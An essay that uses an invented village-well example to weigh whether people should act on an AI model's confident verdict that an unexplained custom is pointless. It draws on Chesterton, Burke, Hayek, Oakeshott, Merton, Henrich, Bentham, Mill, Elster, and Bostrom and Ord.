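# AI recommendations to abolish customs whose function is unknown

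## When an AI calls a custom pointless and nobody knows what the custom does

Most long-lived groups follow some rules that their members cannot explain. People now ask AI models about such rules, and a model may well answer that a rule serves no purpose and should be abolished. If the members cannot name a purpose either, they have to decide whether that answer is reason enough to drop the rule. Hardly anyone has written about this exact situation, but lawyers, sociologists and political philosophers have long argued about customs whose reasons have vanished, and much of what they say can be applied here with some care.

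In an invented example, a village has an upper well that nobody may draw from in the month after harvest. The nearest other water is a forty-minute walk away, so one round trip a day takes a household about forty hours over the month. The rule is unwritten, and the oldest villagers can say only that this is what one does, or that their grandparents were strict about it. A district office describes the rule to an AI model and asks for advice. The model answers, without hedging, that the rule does nothing and that the village should end it.

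That answer, which this report calls the verdict, combines a finding (the rule has no purpose) with a recommendation (drop it). A sensible person could accept either without the other. The villagers might agree that the rule does nothing and keep it out of affection. Or they might doubt the finding but end the rule anyway, because forty hours of carrying water is too much work for an uncertain benefit.

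### Custom and function

A custom is a practice or rule that a group keeps up by example and expectation, usually without a written statement of its purpose. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield point out in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) that participants take many norms for granted as "the way things are done". Groups enforce such norms through criticism and exclusion as well as courts. In the village, no official fines anyone, but neighbours would criticise a woman who drew from the upper well in the wrong month, and her children would learn the rule by listening.

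A custom can bind people without anyone supplying a reason for it. In *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that the authority of the common law's maxims "rests entirely upon general reception and usage". He accepted as valid a parish custom that kept everyone's livestock off the common until the third of October, while admitting that it would be hard to show why that day and not the day before or after. Keeping cattle off the grass for part of the year plausibly helps the grass, though the exact date may be an accident. So if a villager cannot say why the well closes for a month and not for three weeks, that gives little reason to think the closure itself is pointless.

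The function of a custom is an effect that benefits the people who keep it, whether or not anyone intended the effect or knows of it. This follows the sociologist Robert Merton (1957), who in *Manifest and Latent Functions* called a function manifest when people intend and recognise it and latent when they do neither. His best-known illustration is the Hopi rain ceremony. Meteorologists agree that the ceremony brings no rain, and an observer who considers nothing else will call it superstition. Merton thought this was name-calling, because it doesn't explain what the ceremony does in the life of the group. The ceremony brings scattered members together for a common activity, and that may be its real benefit to them, even if it is far from the purpose they would give. Merton insisted that motive and function vary independently. A villager with a confident story about the well (the spirit of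 the water is resting, say) would therefore know the village's motive but might not know the function.

The rule about the well is a harder case than the rain ceremony in one respect, because the village gives no purpose for it. The Hopi did state a purpose, so an observer could test it and, once it failed, had a reason to look for another function. Merton noticed that sociologists look for latent functions mostly when a practice plainly can't achieve its official goal, and are less likely to do so in other cases. This suggests that a rule like the village's could easily escape study.

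It also matters who benefits from a custom. Merton tied every function to a "specified unit", which might be one person, a subgroup or a whole society, and the historian Jerry Muller stresses in *A Mertonian Toolkit* that the same institution can serve some groups and harm others. Suppose the closed month saves the well water for a family with a large herd while poorer households do the carrying. The rule has a function for the herders but only burdens their neighbours. An AI that reported "no purpose" would be wrong, though its advice to end the rule might still be good.

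### What "nobody knows" can mean

People say "nobody knows what it's for" about three different situations. Sometimes only outsiders don't know. The district office has no idea why the well closes, but any villager could explain it if asked. Sometimes the people who keep the custom don't know either, yet it does something for them. The pause might let the well refill after a dry summer, for example, without anyone having connected the two. And sometimes the custom has no function. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats norms as a kind of technology. Norms often fit their local environment well, which suggests that they arose because they met a need or solved a recurring problem, but the theory also leaves considerable room for arbitrariness. A rule can begin by accident, or continue for a century after the problem it solved has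 disappeared.

In the well example, the villagers have already failed to explain the rule, so asking them will not help. The rule may have a hidden function or none, and in both cases the villagers would see a closed well and grandparents who can't explain it. A custom's function is unknown when nobody can say what the custom does. The AI goes further and concludes that the rule has no function, but nothing the villagers have told the office supports that conclusion.

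### Chesterton's fence

The passage people usually cite here comes from "The Drift from Domesticity", a chapter in the English writer G. K. Chesterton's 1929 book *The Thing*. A modern reformer sees no use in a fence across a road and proposes to clear it away. Chesterton writes that a more intelligent reformer should reply, "I certainly won't let you clear it away", and send him off to think. When the first reformer can come back and say that he does see the use of it, the second can tell him, "I may allow you to destroy it."

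Many people know a shorter version, which is never to take a fence down until you know why somebody put it up. *Taking a Fence Down*, from the Society of G.K. Chesterton, traces that wording to a 1945 notebook in which John F. Kennedy credited it to Chesterton. On the discussion site LessWrong, the principle has become a rule that reforms should wait until the reformers understand the reasoning behind the existing arrangement. These summaries are fair, but they leave out the gatekeeper, who in the original refuses permission to a person who has admitted that he does not understand the thing he wants to remove.

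The passage sets a condition on who may take the fence down but doesn't claim that the fence is useful. In the longer text, which Muehlenberg reprints in *On Chesterton's Fence*, Chesterton says outright that a reformer who has learned the history may conclude that the purposes were bad, have become bad, or are no longer served by the fence. He adds that because Joan of Arc knew why women wore skirts, nobody had a better right not to wear one. He does lean towards the fence at one point, when he calls it "extremely probable" that someone who finds a human creation entirely meaningless has overlooked a whole side of the question. Strictly, that is a remark about the observer, though it is hard to read without expecting the fence to have some purpose.

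The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Lecture 57* notes that Chesterton first wrote the essays in the book for Catholic publications, and this one goes on to defend the family household. But he also meant the principle to cover trifles, and mentions a duchess who wants to play leapfrog, so it covers the well rule too.

A custom fits Chesterton's argument less neatly than a fence does. He says a fence did not grow where it stands, and that someone had a reason for thinking it would be good for somebody. But customs may well grow without anyone planning them. The sociologist William Graham Sumner, whom Merton quotes, held that customs arise from repeated acts by which people meet their needs, and that the results were "never foreseen or intended". Perhaps a village's upper well tasted bad one autumn, people avoided it for a month, and their children copied them. A rule that began this way has no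 designer whose reason anyone could recover, but it might still do the village some good.

Chesterton also doesn't distinguish seeing the use of a thing from knowing how it arose and what people meant it to do, though here someone could have one kind of knowledge without the other. The villagers have neither. If both are lost for good, nobody can ever meet his condition for abolishing the custom, which is the obvious objection to the rule.

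The AI's verdict sounds very much like that of Chesterton's modern reformer, "I don't see the use of this", delivered with more assurance. The same model could have met Chesterton's condition with a different answer. Suppose it had reported that drovers once watered their herds at the upper well on the way back from the autumn market, that the village closed it to residents so that the animals would not drain it, and that no drover has come through since the railway opened. The office could check that account against the market records, whereas "The rule does nothing" gives it nothing to look up.

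### Lost reasons and unreliable ones

A custom is opaque when nobody can inspect the reasons for it, because people have forgotten them or never put them into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism* describes a tradition in which this is ordinary, and people today have duties whose original reasons, if anyone ever saw them, have disappeared. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman whom most later conservatives take as their master, held that institutions contain a practical wisdom that people hand down through culture but mostly cannot state as theory. He may be right, but people would be just as unable to explain a custom that contained no wisdom. They can still observe who keeps the custom, how strictly, and what happens in a year when somebody breaks it.

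An AI model is opaque in a different way, because it does offer reasons, usually many. Asked to defend its verdict, it might write that the well holds enough water all year, that the long walk is a burden on the old, and that the rule has no religious meaning. But a language model generates its explanation the same way it generated its answer, a few characters at a time, from a huge set of numerical settings fixed in training. Nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes what produced the answer. The office's own phrasing may have influenced the verdict. If its letter had described "a tradition our elders value" instead of "an old rule that residents complain about", the model might have reached the opposite verdict and defended it just as fluently. The office can still measure whether the well holds enough water in October, whatever led the model to mention it. It can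 also reword the question, or put it to a different model, to see whether the verdict holds, but it cannot question the people who first closed the well.

### A claim that something is absent

The well rule is something the villagers do, and it contains no claim about the water or the AI that could conflict with the AI's answer. The villagers say only that they do not know what the rule does, which does not contradict the AI's verdict. Their position therefore differs from that of a person whose two advisers disagree. Two doctors who disagree about a rash are answering the same question, so the patient can compare their records or ask each of them what the other has missed.

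Households have put up with forty hours of carrying every year for longer than anyone remembers, which counts against the AI's verdict and needs explaining. Some people will take it as good evidence that the custom has a benefit, while others will say that people keep up almost anything their neighbours expect of them. That disagreement is about how customs survive in general, so the AI's confidence about this particular one does not settle it.

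*Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) argues that settled norms can reflect accumulated practical experience, so AI practices that depart from them must be justified. The paper calls for a "measured conservatism" toward such norms but explicitly rejects keeping them uncritically. However, it is about AI systems that break a setting's norms during use, and a model that recommends ending a rule has not yet broken any norm. The demand for justification applies more easily to the district office, which would have to act on the recommendation.

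An AI's claim that a rule does nothing is harder to check than a claim that it has a particular effect. If the AI had answered that the rule prevents fever, somebody could count fevers. The claim that it does nothing covers every effect the rule might have, including effects on the water, on the animals, and on who meets whom along the path. Such a claim is only as reliable as the search behind it. A plumber who runs a detector over a wall and reports no pipe behind it is believable because the detector would have beeped if there were one. For an AI, reliability is a matter of probability, above all of how often it answers "no purpose" about customs that have one.

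Merton describes how researchers in the Hawthorne studies at the Western Electric company spent some two and a half years on problems such as whether the strength of the lighting affected workers' output. Output rose in the group whose lighting they changed, whether they turned it up or down, and it also rose in the control group, where the lighting stayed the same. The researchers had paid no attention to how the experiment affected relations among the workers, or between the workers and the people in charge of the test room. Merton thought they missed this because they lacked the concept of a latent social function, not because the study was badly designed. Without that concept, they worked as engineers would. An AI that considered only water supply, water quality and walking distance could be wrong about the well in the same way, even if all its facts were correct.

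The village has roughly three options. It can keep the closed month until somebody learns what it does. It can follow the AI's advice, because the burden of the carrying is known and the custom's benefit is a guess. Or the office can leave the decision to the villagers, whatever the model answered. Supporters of these options disagree about what happened when earlier reformers removed customs of this kind, and about whether a rule with no direct use can still support a group. They also disagree about how far to trust an AI that finds no purpose, what changes when one model gives the same advice to ten thousand villages, and how anyone should choose while these questions are unsettled.

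## The case for keeping the custom until its use is known

People who would keep the upper well closed need not believe that the closure does any good, since the question is what the village should do while nobody knows. They hold that a custom's long survival is some evidence of its value, that one reasoner, however clever, cannot work out from scratch what generations of use have put into it, and that a group may be unable to recover a custom once it has gone. They conclude that whoever wants to end the custom has to make the case for it. The argument took shape in attacks on the French Revolution, and each step needs some adjusting before it applies to an AI adviser.

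### What survival is evidence of

Edmund Burke wrote *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) when the National Assembly planned to replace the country's old divisions with eighty-one equal squares. He defends what he calls prejudice, meaning judgements that people hold from habit and upbringing before they have reasoned about them. He suspected that each person's own stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". He also thought that habit gets people to act in an emergency, when argument alone would leave them hesitating. If a custom forbids drawing water for one month each year, and the ban protects the supply, a household that obeys from habit will protect it even in a bad year, when one that reconsiders the ban annually may persuade itself to take a bucket.

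Burke doesn't explain how the wisdom got into the customs. The economist Friedrich Hayek proposed a mechanism in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973). He argues that rules of conduct spread because the groups that kept them did better than other groups and displaced those groups. Nobody has to choose a rule for its effect, or even notice the effect. Often the rule brings no recognisable benefit to the person who follows it and only improves the group's chances of surviving. On this account, a woman who carries water for a month would feel the burden every day and might never see the benefit, even if the closure had brought the village through several droughts.

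A custom's survival is weaker evidence that it is useful than it seems. Hayek himself writes that only some of the rules in an advanced society survived because they were useful, and he rejects attempts to judge which rules are right from how they evolved. He also ties a rule's success to the environment in which people kept it, so a rule that helped in 1800 may do nothing now. People who would act on the AI's advice point out that customs can also survive for reasons other than usefulness.

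Andrew Bushnell's *Order and the Reason to be Conservative* (2022) defends the idea that institutions store a society's experience, provided they correspond to the world outside people's heads and fit together with one another. The district office could check whether the closed month meets the second condition. If the harvest, the herding and the market calendar are all planned around it, the village has some reason to think the closure matters. The rule's age counts for less if it has no connection to anything else people do.

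The AI's verdict should therefore account for the rule's age, and the office could ask the model to do so. The model may have a good explanation for why the rule has lasted (habit, say, or the interest of one family with a large herd), but a verdict based only on its present drawbacks leaves out one of the few facts the village has about it.

### A plausible purpose and the real one

*The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, gives the best-known example of a custom that serves people better than their own reasoning would. The Tukanoan peoples of the Colombian Amazon rely heavily on bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide when crushed or chewed. The women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate it into fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make it safe to drink, but leave the fibre and starch to stand for two more days before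 baking them. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

The traditional preparation of bitter cassava protects people from chronic cyanide poisoning, but most of it looks unnecessary. Boiling the roots is enough to remove the bitter taste and prevent the vomiting and diarrhoea that follow a large dose of cyanide. However, boiling alone leaves enough cyanide to cause thyroid swelling, nerve damage and sometimes paralysis of the legs in people who eat the root for years.

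Henrich asks readers to imagine a Tukanoan mother who decides that the inherited procedure is meant to remove bitterness, tries shorter methods, and finds that boiling is enough. Her children do not fall ill at first, and she gains several hours a day to look after them. The damage appears years later, when nobody would think to connect it with the change in cooking.

She is right that the long procedure removes the bitterness, though her account is incomplete. She could have explained this use to Chesterton's gatekeeper and received his permission to shorten the procedure. The case therefore supports caution about customs, but it also exposes a gap in Chesterton's rule, which lets a reformer proceed once he sees one use, even if the custom has others.

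The same thing could happen at the well. Suppose the AI had given the better answer imagined earlier, about the drovers, and the office had confirmed it from the market records and opened the well. If the closed month had also let the well refill before winter, opening it would have harmed the village even though the explanation about the drovers was true.

The mother in Henrich's example is invented, and his nearest real evidence concerns people who never had the custom rather than people who dropped it. Portuguese traders took manioc from South America to West Africa in the sixteenth century without the Amazonian methods of processing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning remains a health problem in parts of Africa today. That history shows how slowly people can rediscover a hidden purpose, even when their health depends on it. But Henrich chose manioc processing because its hidden function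 is so striking, so the example can't show how often unexplained customs have one.

A present-day AI model would very probably warn the mother about cyanide, because toxicologists long ago published the chemistry that explains what the custom does, but nobody has worked out and written down what the custom at the well does.

### Is an AI model Oakeshott's rationalist?

The mother had a method and a way of testing it, but she still lacked some knowledge that the custom contained. The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott tried to describe this kind of knowledge in his essay "Rationalism in Politics", first published in 1947. He distinguishes technical knowledge, which people can put into rules and learn from a book, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use and which people pick up by spending time with someone who has it. In one of his examples, a cookery book contains technique,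 but nobody becomes a cook from the book alone. Oakeshott's rationalist believes that all knowledge is technical, and so would keep an institution only if someone can state and show its usefulness.

Oakeshott repeats an old Chinese story about a wheelwright who tells a duke that the book he is reading contains only the dregs of dead men. The wheelwright knows by feel how fast to strike the chisel but cannot explain it even to his own son, so he assumes that what the dead really knew died with them.

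A language model has learned mostly from text, like someone who has read many cookery books but never cooked. If Oakeshott is right, it lacks the kind of knowledge that customs carry, and its confidence shows only that it doesn't account for the missing knowledge.

The claim that a system trained on text can only have technical knowledge is partly fair but too strong, because text contains more than rules that somebody formulated. Letters, diaries and arguments on farming forums record a lot of practice in passing, and a model in training picks up patterns that no writer ever spelled out. Hayek's example of people following rules they cannot state is a child learning to speak, who can form complicated sentences the child has never heard. A model has acquired something comparable for written language, but this feel for prose doesn't help it much with practical matters such as wells.

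A more serious limit is that a model may lack the relevant local facts. Hayek's main charge against planners is that they suffer from what he calls the synoptic delusion, the fiction that one mind can have all the relevant facts. He mocks an enthusiast for planning who dreamed of an "art of simultaneous thinking" that would take in many related phenomena at once. A model trained on a large part of everything people have written comes closer to that dream than any planner Hayek knew of. But he was worried about particular facts scattered among many people, such as how low the water stood in one dry autumn or whose goats fell ill the year somebody broke the rule. More training text will not supply those facts if no one wrote them down, though the villagers could tell the model if someone asked them.

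Oakeshott's criticism of rationalism applies better to the conclusion that a custom has no purpose than to the AI that reaches it. Anyone, whether a minister, a villager or a model, who infers "there is no purpose" from "I can't state a purpose" is reasoning as Oakeshott's rationalist does. A model with the same training would avoid the error if it answered, "I can find no purpose, and these are the things I had no way to check."

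People may also trust the verdict because an AI seems to stand outside every tradition. Hayek thought nobody could do that. In a 1970 lecture, printed as *The Errors of Constructivism* (1978), he attacked the idea that because people made their institutions they must be able to alter them at will. In a passage reprinted in the economics blog Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024), he calls it an illusion that reason lets anyone judge a civilisation from outside, and says people can only confront one part of it with the others. That seems true of a language model as well. Its knowledge of villages comes from people who write about them, so when it judges an unwritten rule it sets their assumptions against those of people who mostly don't write.

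Oakeshott also thought rationalist politics appealed most to inexperienced rulers, who lack the upbringing that would have taught them to govern and want a crib to make up for it. Machiavelli wrote such a crib for new princes, but Oakeshott credited him with knowing its limits, since he offered the prince his own services along with the book. The district office is in the prince's position, with authority over the well but no experience of fetching water from it. Burke advised people in that position to call in "the farmer and the physician, rather than the professor of metaphysics".

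### How hard it is to bring a custom back

Burke observes that a frenzied crowd can destroy more in half an hour than careful people can build in a hundred years. He says demolition tempts clever people because the defects of an old institution are visible and take little ability to point out, while no one can find the defects of an arrangement that has never existed. An AI asked about the well can likewise count the forty hours of carrying easily, but it would struggle to see any harm the closure prevents, because that harm doesn't happen.

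Brad Littlejohn's *Society is Not Software* (2026) applies Burke's argument to AI policy. It describes a government official who wanted to let AI spread freely and pass laws against particular harms as they appeared, and who called this Burkean. Littlejohn answers that the official was treating society like software. A company can patch a bad software release overnight, but people reorganise their lives around a new technology, so a later law has to undo their habits as well. Littlejohn is writing about new products, but the same could happen if the village removed an old rule. Once the well stays open all year, households may sell the donkeys and the big water jars, and children will grow up without hearing that the month matters.

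English common law drew a similar distinction between not using a customary right and losing it. Blackstone writes that if the people of a parish have a customary right to water their cattle at a certain pool, they can leave the pool unused for ten years and keep the custom, though it becomes harder to prove. But if the right itself lapses for a single day, the custom ends, because reviving it would count as starting a new one. Likewise, a village that stops observing the closure for a few years might resume it, but to bring it back after formally abolishing it, the village would have to persuade everyone to accept a new rule, and this time people would ask what the rule was for.

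Some customs are much harder to restore than others, so the strength of this step in the argument depends on the custom. The skill of processing manioc takes years to learn and would disappear with the last woman who had it. Closing a well takes no skill, so a village that gave up the custom and regretted it after one autumn, while the grandparents were still alive to insist on it, could probably resume it, unless the harm was lasting, such as a collapsed shaft or a poisoned spring. Someone would have to watch for the harm, however, and an AI that answers one question and hears nothing more about the village cannot do that.

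### Who has to prove what

A presumption is a rule about which side must prove its case and what happens if it cannot. Courts presume innocence, so a prosecutor who fails to prove guilt loses. Descartes refused to accept as true anything he could not derive from clear and distinct premises. Hayek describes how Descartes's followers applied the same test to social rules, turning an older presumption in favour of established customs into a presumption against them. The AI in the well case relies on this reversed presumption when it treats its failure to find a purpose as sufficient reason to end the rule.

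Defenders of custom want to restore the original presumption in its favor. Littlejohn quotes Richard Hooker, the sixteenth-century theologian who defended the practices of the Church of England against reformers. Hooker told the reformers to act as plaintiffs and show both that the existing order should go and that their proposed order should replace it. The second requirement applies to the village too, though it is easy to overlook because abolishing a rule seems to add nothing. Keeping the well open in the month after harvest is also an arrangement, with its own effects on the water and on who uses it, and nobody has tried it within living memory.

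If the office accepts this, the AI's confidence in its verdict does not help meet the burden of proof. Burke complained that the French reformers had no respect for the wisdom of others and made up for it with "a very full measure of confidence in their own". The model would have to supply evidence the office could check, such as the well's depth through a dry October, or what happened in a neighbouring village that opened its well years ago.

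However, the three earlier steps don't settle who should bear the burden, because that also depends on how much hardship waiting causes and for whom. A presumption in favour of the closure causes little hardship for the official who applies it or for a family that owns a donkey, but an old couple without one has to go on foot every autumn. The better the evidence that a custom is hurting someone, the less reasonable it seems to make that person wait for a full explanation. Burke's own formula has a qualification that points the same way. He asks for "infinite caution" before pulling down an edifice that has served society's common purposes tolerably well for ages, and people who suffer under a custom can deny that it has done so.

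### Objections to the rule itself

Chesterton tells the reformer to go away and think, but never says when he may stop. A village that took this literally could keep the closure for thirty years while it looked for the use, and each household would spend 1,200 hours carrying water. The search could never finish, because someone can always suggest another function. A model can speed up the search by going through old records and suggesting things to measure. But it can also produce twenty possible functions in a minute, and if the village has to rule out each of them, the closure will never end. Burke says that thoughtful people who look for the latent wisdom in a prejudice "seldom fail" to find it. He meant this as praise for prejudice, but it is also a reason to doubt the search, since an ingenious person or a model can find some wisdom in nearly anything. The obvious remedy is to limit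 the inquiry in advance, in proportion to what is at stake. The office might plan to measure the water through one dry season, ask in the neighbouring villages and go through the market records, then decide on the evidence it has.

A rule that requires knowing why people started a custom before abolishing it is also a problem when the origins are lost. A village with good archives could change its customs, while one that had lost its papers in a fire would have to keep them all, though the fire doesn't seem to make them more valuable.

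Demanding to know a custom's origin is also misplaced when the custom grew up unplanned, as Sumner thought customs do. Hayek, borrowing from the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Ferguson, calls such things "the result of human action but not of human design". Archives would not help explain such a rule, though someone could still find out what it does.

Even when people can discover why a custom began, that may not be its present use. Burke accepted this, saying that people judge old establishments by their effects, and that such establishments often achieve their ends by means that don't fit what we imagine was the original scheme. This answers the view that a custom must be useless once its first purpose has lapsed, as in the story of the drovers. It also undercuts the argument for keeping a custom out of respect for its founders. Norman Barry's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* (1982)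 recounts that Carl Menger, who founded the Austrian school of economics to which Hayek belonged, insisted that a law's value depends on its usefulness and not on its origin. Menger added that English common law had often proved harmful and that legislation had often improved it.

These objections seriously weaken the popular version of the rule, under which people should find out why a custom was started before abolishing it. They weaken the rule less if people are instead expected to find out what the custom does now.

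### A strict and a moderate reading

On a strict reading, the village must keep the closed month until somebody can state its use, however long that takes and whatever the village loses by waiting. The texts give this reading some support. Chesterton's gatekeeper flatly refuses permission, and Burke says that the English cherish their prejudices "because they are prejudices", and more so the longer they have lasted. The strict reading is also practical, because nobody has to judge how much inquiry is enough. But its defenders can answer the objection about lost origins only by accepting that some rules will bind people forever for no reason that anyone will ever learn. It also fails to prevent the manioc mistake, because a reformer who had found one true use would be free to abolish the custom.

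On a moderate reading, not knowing a custom's use is a reason to go slowly and investigate properly, and it leaves open what the village should do afterwards. Most of what Burke and Hayek wrote fits this reading better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates Burkean conservatives from reactionaries partly on this ground, and quotes Burke's remark that a state without the means of some change lacks the means of its conservation. He preferred to take one step, watch its effect, and use what he learned in the next. He added that every plan he had seen had gained from the remarks of people "much inferior in understanding" to whoever was leading the work. In the village, that means showing the AI's advice to the people who fetch the water before acting on it, even if the model's hydrology is far better than theirs.

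Hayek states the moderate position most clearly in his lecture. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021) reproduces, he says that a social scientist must be free to examine and judge every value of a society, but that people cannot question all of its values at once. Hayek also thought that ignorance was a reason for liberty. In a passage in *The Essential F. A. Hayek*, he traces Milton, Locke and Mill's case for tolerance to the recognition of how little anyone knows. If no one can be sure that the closure is useful, no one can be sure that a household is wrong to want to draw water in October, and the village cannot find out unless it lets someone try.

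A single rule about one well, with a drawback that everyone can see, is an easy case for the moderate reading. The case would be much harder if an AI reviewed all of the village's customs in an afternoon and recommended dropping forty of them. It would be inviting the village to redesign its customs wholesale, which Hayek said people cannot do and which James Scott's studies of state planning describe governments attempting. Other customs may also be more entangled than they look, as Bali's water temples proved to be when planners bypassed them.

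The moderate reading requires judgement about when to stop searching, and reasonable people will differ. In the case of the well, though, they could agree on most of what to look for. Suppose the water stays high through two dry autumns, the neighbouring villages report no trouble with theirs, and none of the herders or poorer households can name a way they would lose. A strict follower of Chesterton would still keep the well closed, while a moderate one would open it and keep measuring the water, without having learned why it closed.

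## The case for acting on the AI's advice

Supporters of the AI's advice would open the upper well this autumn, whereas a moderate defender of custom would first measure it through two dry autumns. Supporters think eighty more hours of carrying water is too much to ask of each household for a benefit nobody can name. They also think a well-read adviser with nothing at stake in the village deserves a hearing, even if nobody can see how it reached its answer. Most of their arguments predate AI, and these are stronger than the newer ones.

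### Bentham and Mill on inherited rules

In a chapter of *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham criticized the phrase "the wisdom of our ancestors", which politicians of his day used to reject measures because earlier generations would have disliked them. Bentham argued that although an old man usually has more experience than a young one, an earlier generation has less than a later one, which can draw on its own experience and whatever its predecessors reported. He therefore saw earlier times as the world's youth and called their wisdom "the wisdom of the cradle".

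Bentham also asked his opponents to name the wise period they had in mind. Under Henry VIII, the best-informed laymen in England probably sat in the House of Lords, and Bentham doubted that all of them could read. More than a century later, Lord Chief Justice Hale, whom lawyers still revered, admitted that he could not say what theft was, yet he was sure enough about witchcraft to hang people for it. Bentham added that nobody consults ancestors about navigating ships or curing diseases. He thought politicians made an exception for law because powerful people profited from old laws, whereas a chemist gained nothing from old mistakes in chemistry. The district office could therefore ask whether the keenest defenders of the closed month own the large herds. If they do, their respect for the grandparents may deserve less weight.

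Bentham's argument about age works only if earlier generations passed on what they learned. The village inherited the rule about the well without the experience behind it, so its people may know less about the well in a severe drought than their great-grandparents did. Bentham partly allowed for this. He gave little weight to ancestors' opinions but a good deal to the facts of their times, especially their misfortunes, and he accepted "provisional adherence" to existing arrangements while people looked at the evidence. So he would have asked what happened in years when somebody drew from the well after harvest. If nobody could tell him, he would have given the rule's age almost no weight.

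His successor John Stuart Mill gave custom more credit in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that customs are "presumptive evidence" of what experience has taught people, and so have some claim to deference. But the people who began a custom may have had too little experience or misread it. They may also have read it correctly, but circumstances have since changed. The villagers' ancestors might have blamed the well for a fever that came from somewhere else, or closed it for the sake of herds that no longer pass through.

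Mill's other reservation is a problem for the AI's supporters too. He thought that people who follow even a good custom merely because it is the custom get no practice in judging or choosing. Villagers who give up the custom of keeping their well closed merely because an AI recommended it don't get that practice either.

Mill called "the despotism of custom" the standing hindrance to human advancement, and his own use of the idea shows how badly an outsider can misapply it. He claimed that custom ruled completely over "the whole East", and that most of the world therefore had, properly speaking, no history. Mill had worked for decades in the London offices of the East India Company and read an enormous amount about India, but he never went there, and an AI model asked about a village is in a similar position.

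### What keeps a custom going

Defenders of the closed month rely heavily on its having lasted. Bentham and Mill doubted the judgement of the people who started such rules, but a rule might have turned out to work well whatever its founders thought. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster set a condition for arguments of this kind. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, he attacks Marxist writers who assumed that every institution in a capitalist society serves capitalism and persists because it does. When an institution plainly did not serve capitalism, he complains, they claimed that what harmed capitalists now would help them later.

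A reviewer in The New York Review of Books describes the same demand in Elster's work on Marx. On this view, explaining something by its benefits makes no sense until someone shows precisely how individuals' choices bring the result about. Biologists can explain why animals have hearts by saying that hearts pump blood, because animals with better hearts left more offspring. Elster doubted that societies have any such general process.

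Defenders of the closed month can also argue that, even if it does no good in ordinary years, perhaps it helps in droughts, or helped once and will again. They could be right, but the rule's survival supports them only if the benefit somehow led people to keep the rule. Perhaps households that drew water in dry years lost animals, and their neighbours remembered. Hayek suggested another possibility, that groups with useful rules displaced groups without them. In this case, villages with a closed month would have outlasted or absorbed villages without one. If all the surrounding villages draw water throughout the year and are doing just as well, Hayek's process probably did not preserve this rule.

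The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Elster asked for too much. He thought people can know that a benefit explains a practice before they know how, if they find that the practice generally appears wherever it would have that benefit. If villages with slow-filling wells close them after harvest and villages with fast-filling wells never do, most people would conclude that refilling has something to do with it. Elster's answer, as AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation* summarizes it, is that a third factor might explain the pattern. Slow-filling wells might be common in the hills, where people herd animals, and herders might be the ones who want wells closed.

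Even so, the office would learn far more from comparing twenty villages than from the survival of one rule in one of them. An AI model could help collect and compare the records. If it found no pattern, people could examine the evidence behind its verdict.

The anthropologist Manvir Singh explains how useless customs can spread. In *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, he argues that people keep and pass on practices that seem to achieve their goals, and so shape culture into "increasingly effective-seeming forms". People sometimes judge well, as when a hunter compares two spears, but they judge much worse when results are slow or uncertain. They have often failed to see the value of washing their hands or boiling water, and many have believed in healing rituals that do nothing. If the villagers' ancestors closed the well to keep off a winter sickness, most winters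 would have been free of it anyway, and the closure would have seemed to work.

However, this explanation fits the well rather poorly today. No villager can name a benefit of the closure, and everyone feels the burden. If people kept only what seemed useful to them, the rule should have disappeared by now. Either it has a benefit that nobody notices, or something other than apparent usefulness keeps it going. Households may obey because each fears what the others would say. The office could find out by asking each household privately whether it would like the rule to end. If most would, and each believes that the others care about the rule, then its long survival is very weak evidence that it is useful.

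Singh's process can also destroy useful customs. Boiling alone seemed to work for the mother in Henrich's manioc example, and other mothers would have copied her. Because people judge by appearances, there is some reason to distrust both old practices and an intelligent reformer's first impression of them.

### Would the village adopt the rule today?

People may also defend a rule simply because they are used to it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a study in which two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable but more expensive supply than the other, chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of the group with the reliable supply preferred the service they had, as did 58 percent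 of the other group. Under 6 percent of each group chose the other group's service. Bostrom and Ord admit that a single study of this kind might have another explanation, but they think later experiments have ruled out many of the alternatives.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test for status quo bias applies to anything that can vary by degrees. If someone thinks it would be bad either to reduce or to increase some quantity, they have to explain why the present amount is better than anything near it, since most amounts will not be. If they can't, that is a reason to suspect bias.

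The length of the closure is such a quantity. Nobody in the village proposes to close the well for sixty days. If villagers also reject fifteen days, they need some reason for thinking that thirty is about right. Bostrom and Ord consider several ways in which people might meet the challenge, and these work unequally well at the well:

- **Adaptation.** Evolution may have settled a quantity at a good level, as it probably has for the ratio of heart size to body size. Hayek's account of rules would be the equivalent for customs. The argument fails if conditions have changed, or if what helped a group to spread was not good for its members.
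- **Transition costs.** The United States may be right to keep its old units of measurement because switching to the metric system would be so expensive. Opening a well costs very little, and the saving of forty hours would come every year.
- **Risk.** A small gain may not be worth a chance of disaster. Uncertainty alone does not favour the present arrangement, though, because the results of a change may also be better than anyone expected. The expected losses have to be larger than the expected gains.

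Risk is the best of these answers for defenders of the closed month, because a spoiled well would be much worse than a month of carrying water. They would still need to give some idea of how likely the well is to spoil.

Instead of applying the test, people often ask the simpler question of whether the village would adopt the rule today if it did not already have it. Suppose the next village along the road has a similar well that stays open all year. If an official proposed closing it for the month after harvest and could give no reason, the people there would surely refuse. Supporters of the AI's advice regard this as nearly decisive, since the only difference between the two villages is that one already has the rule.

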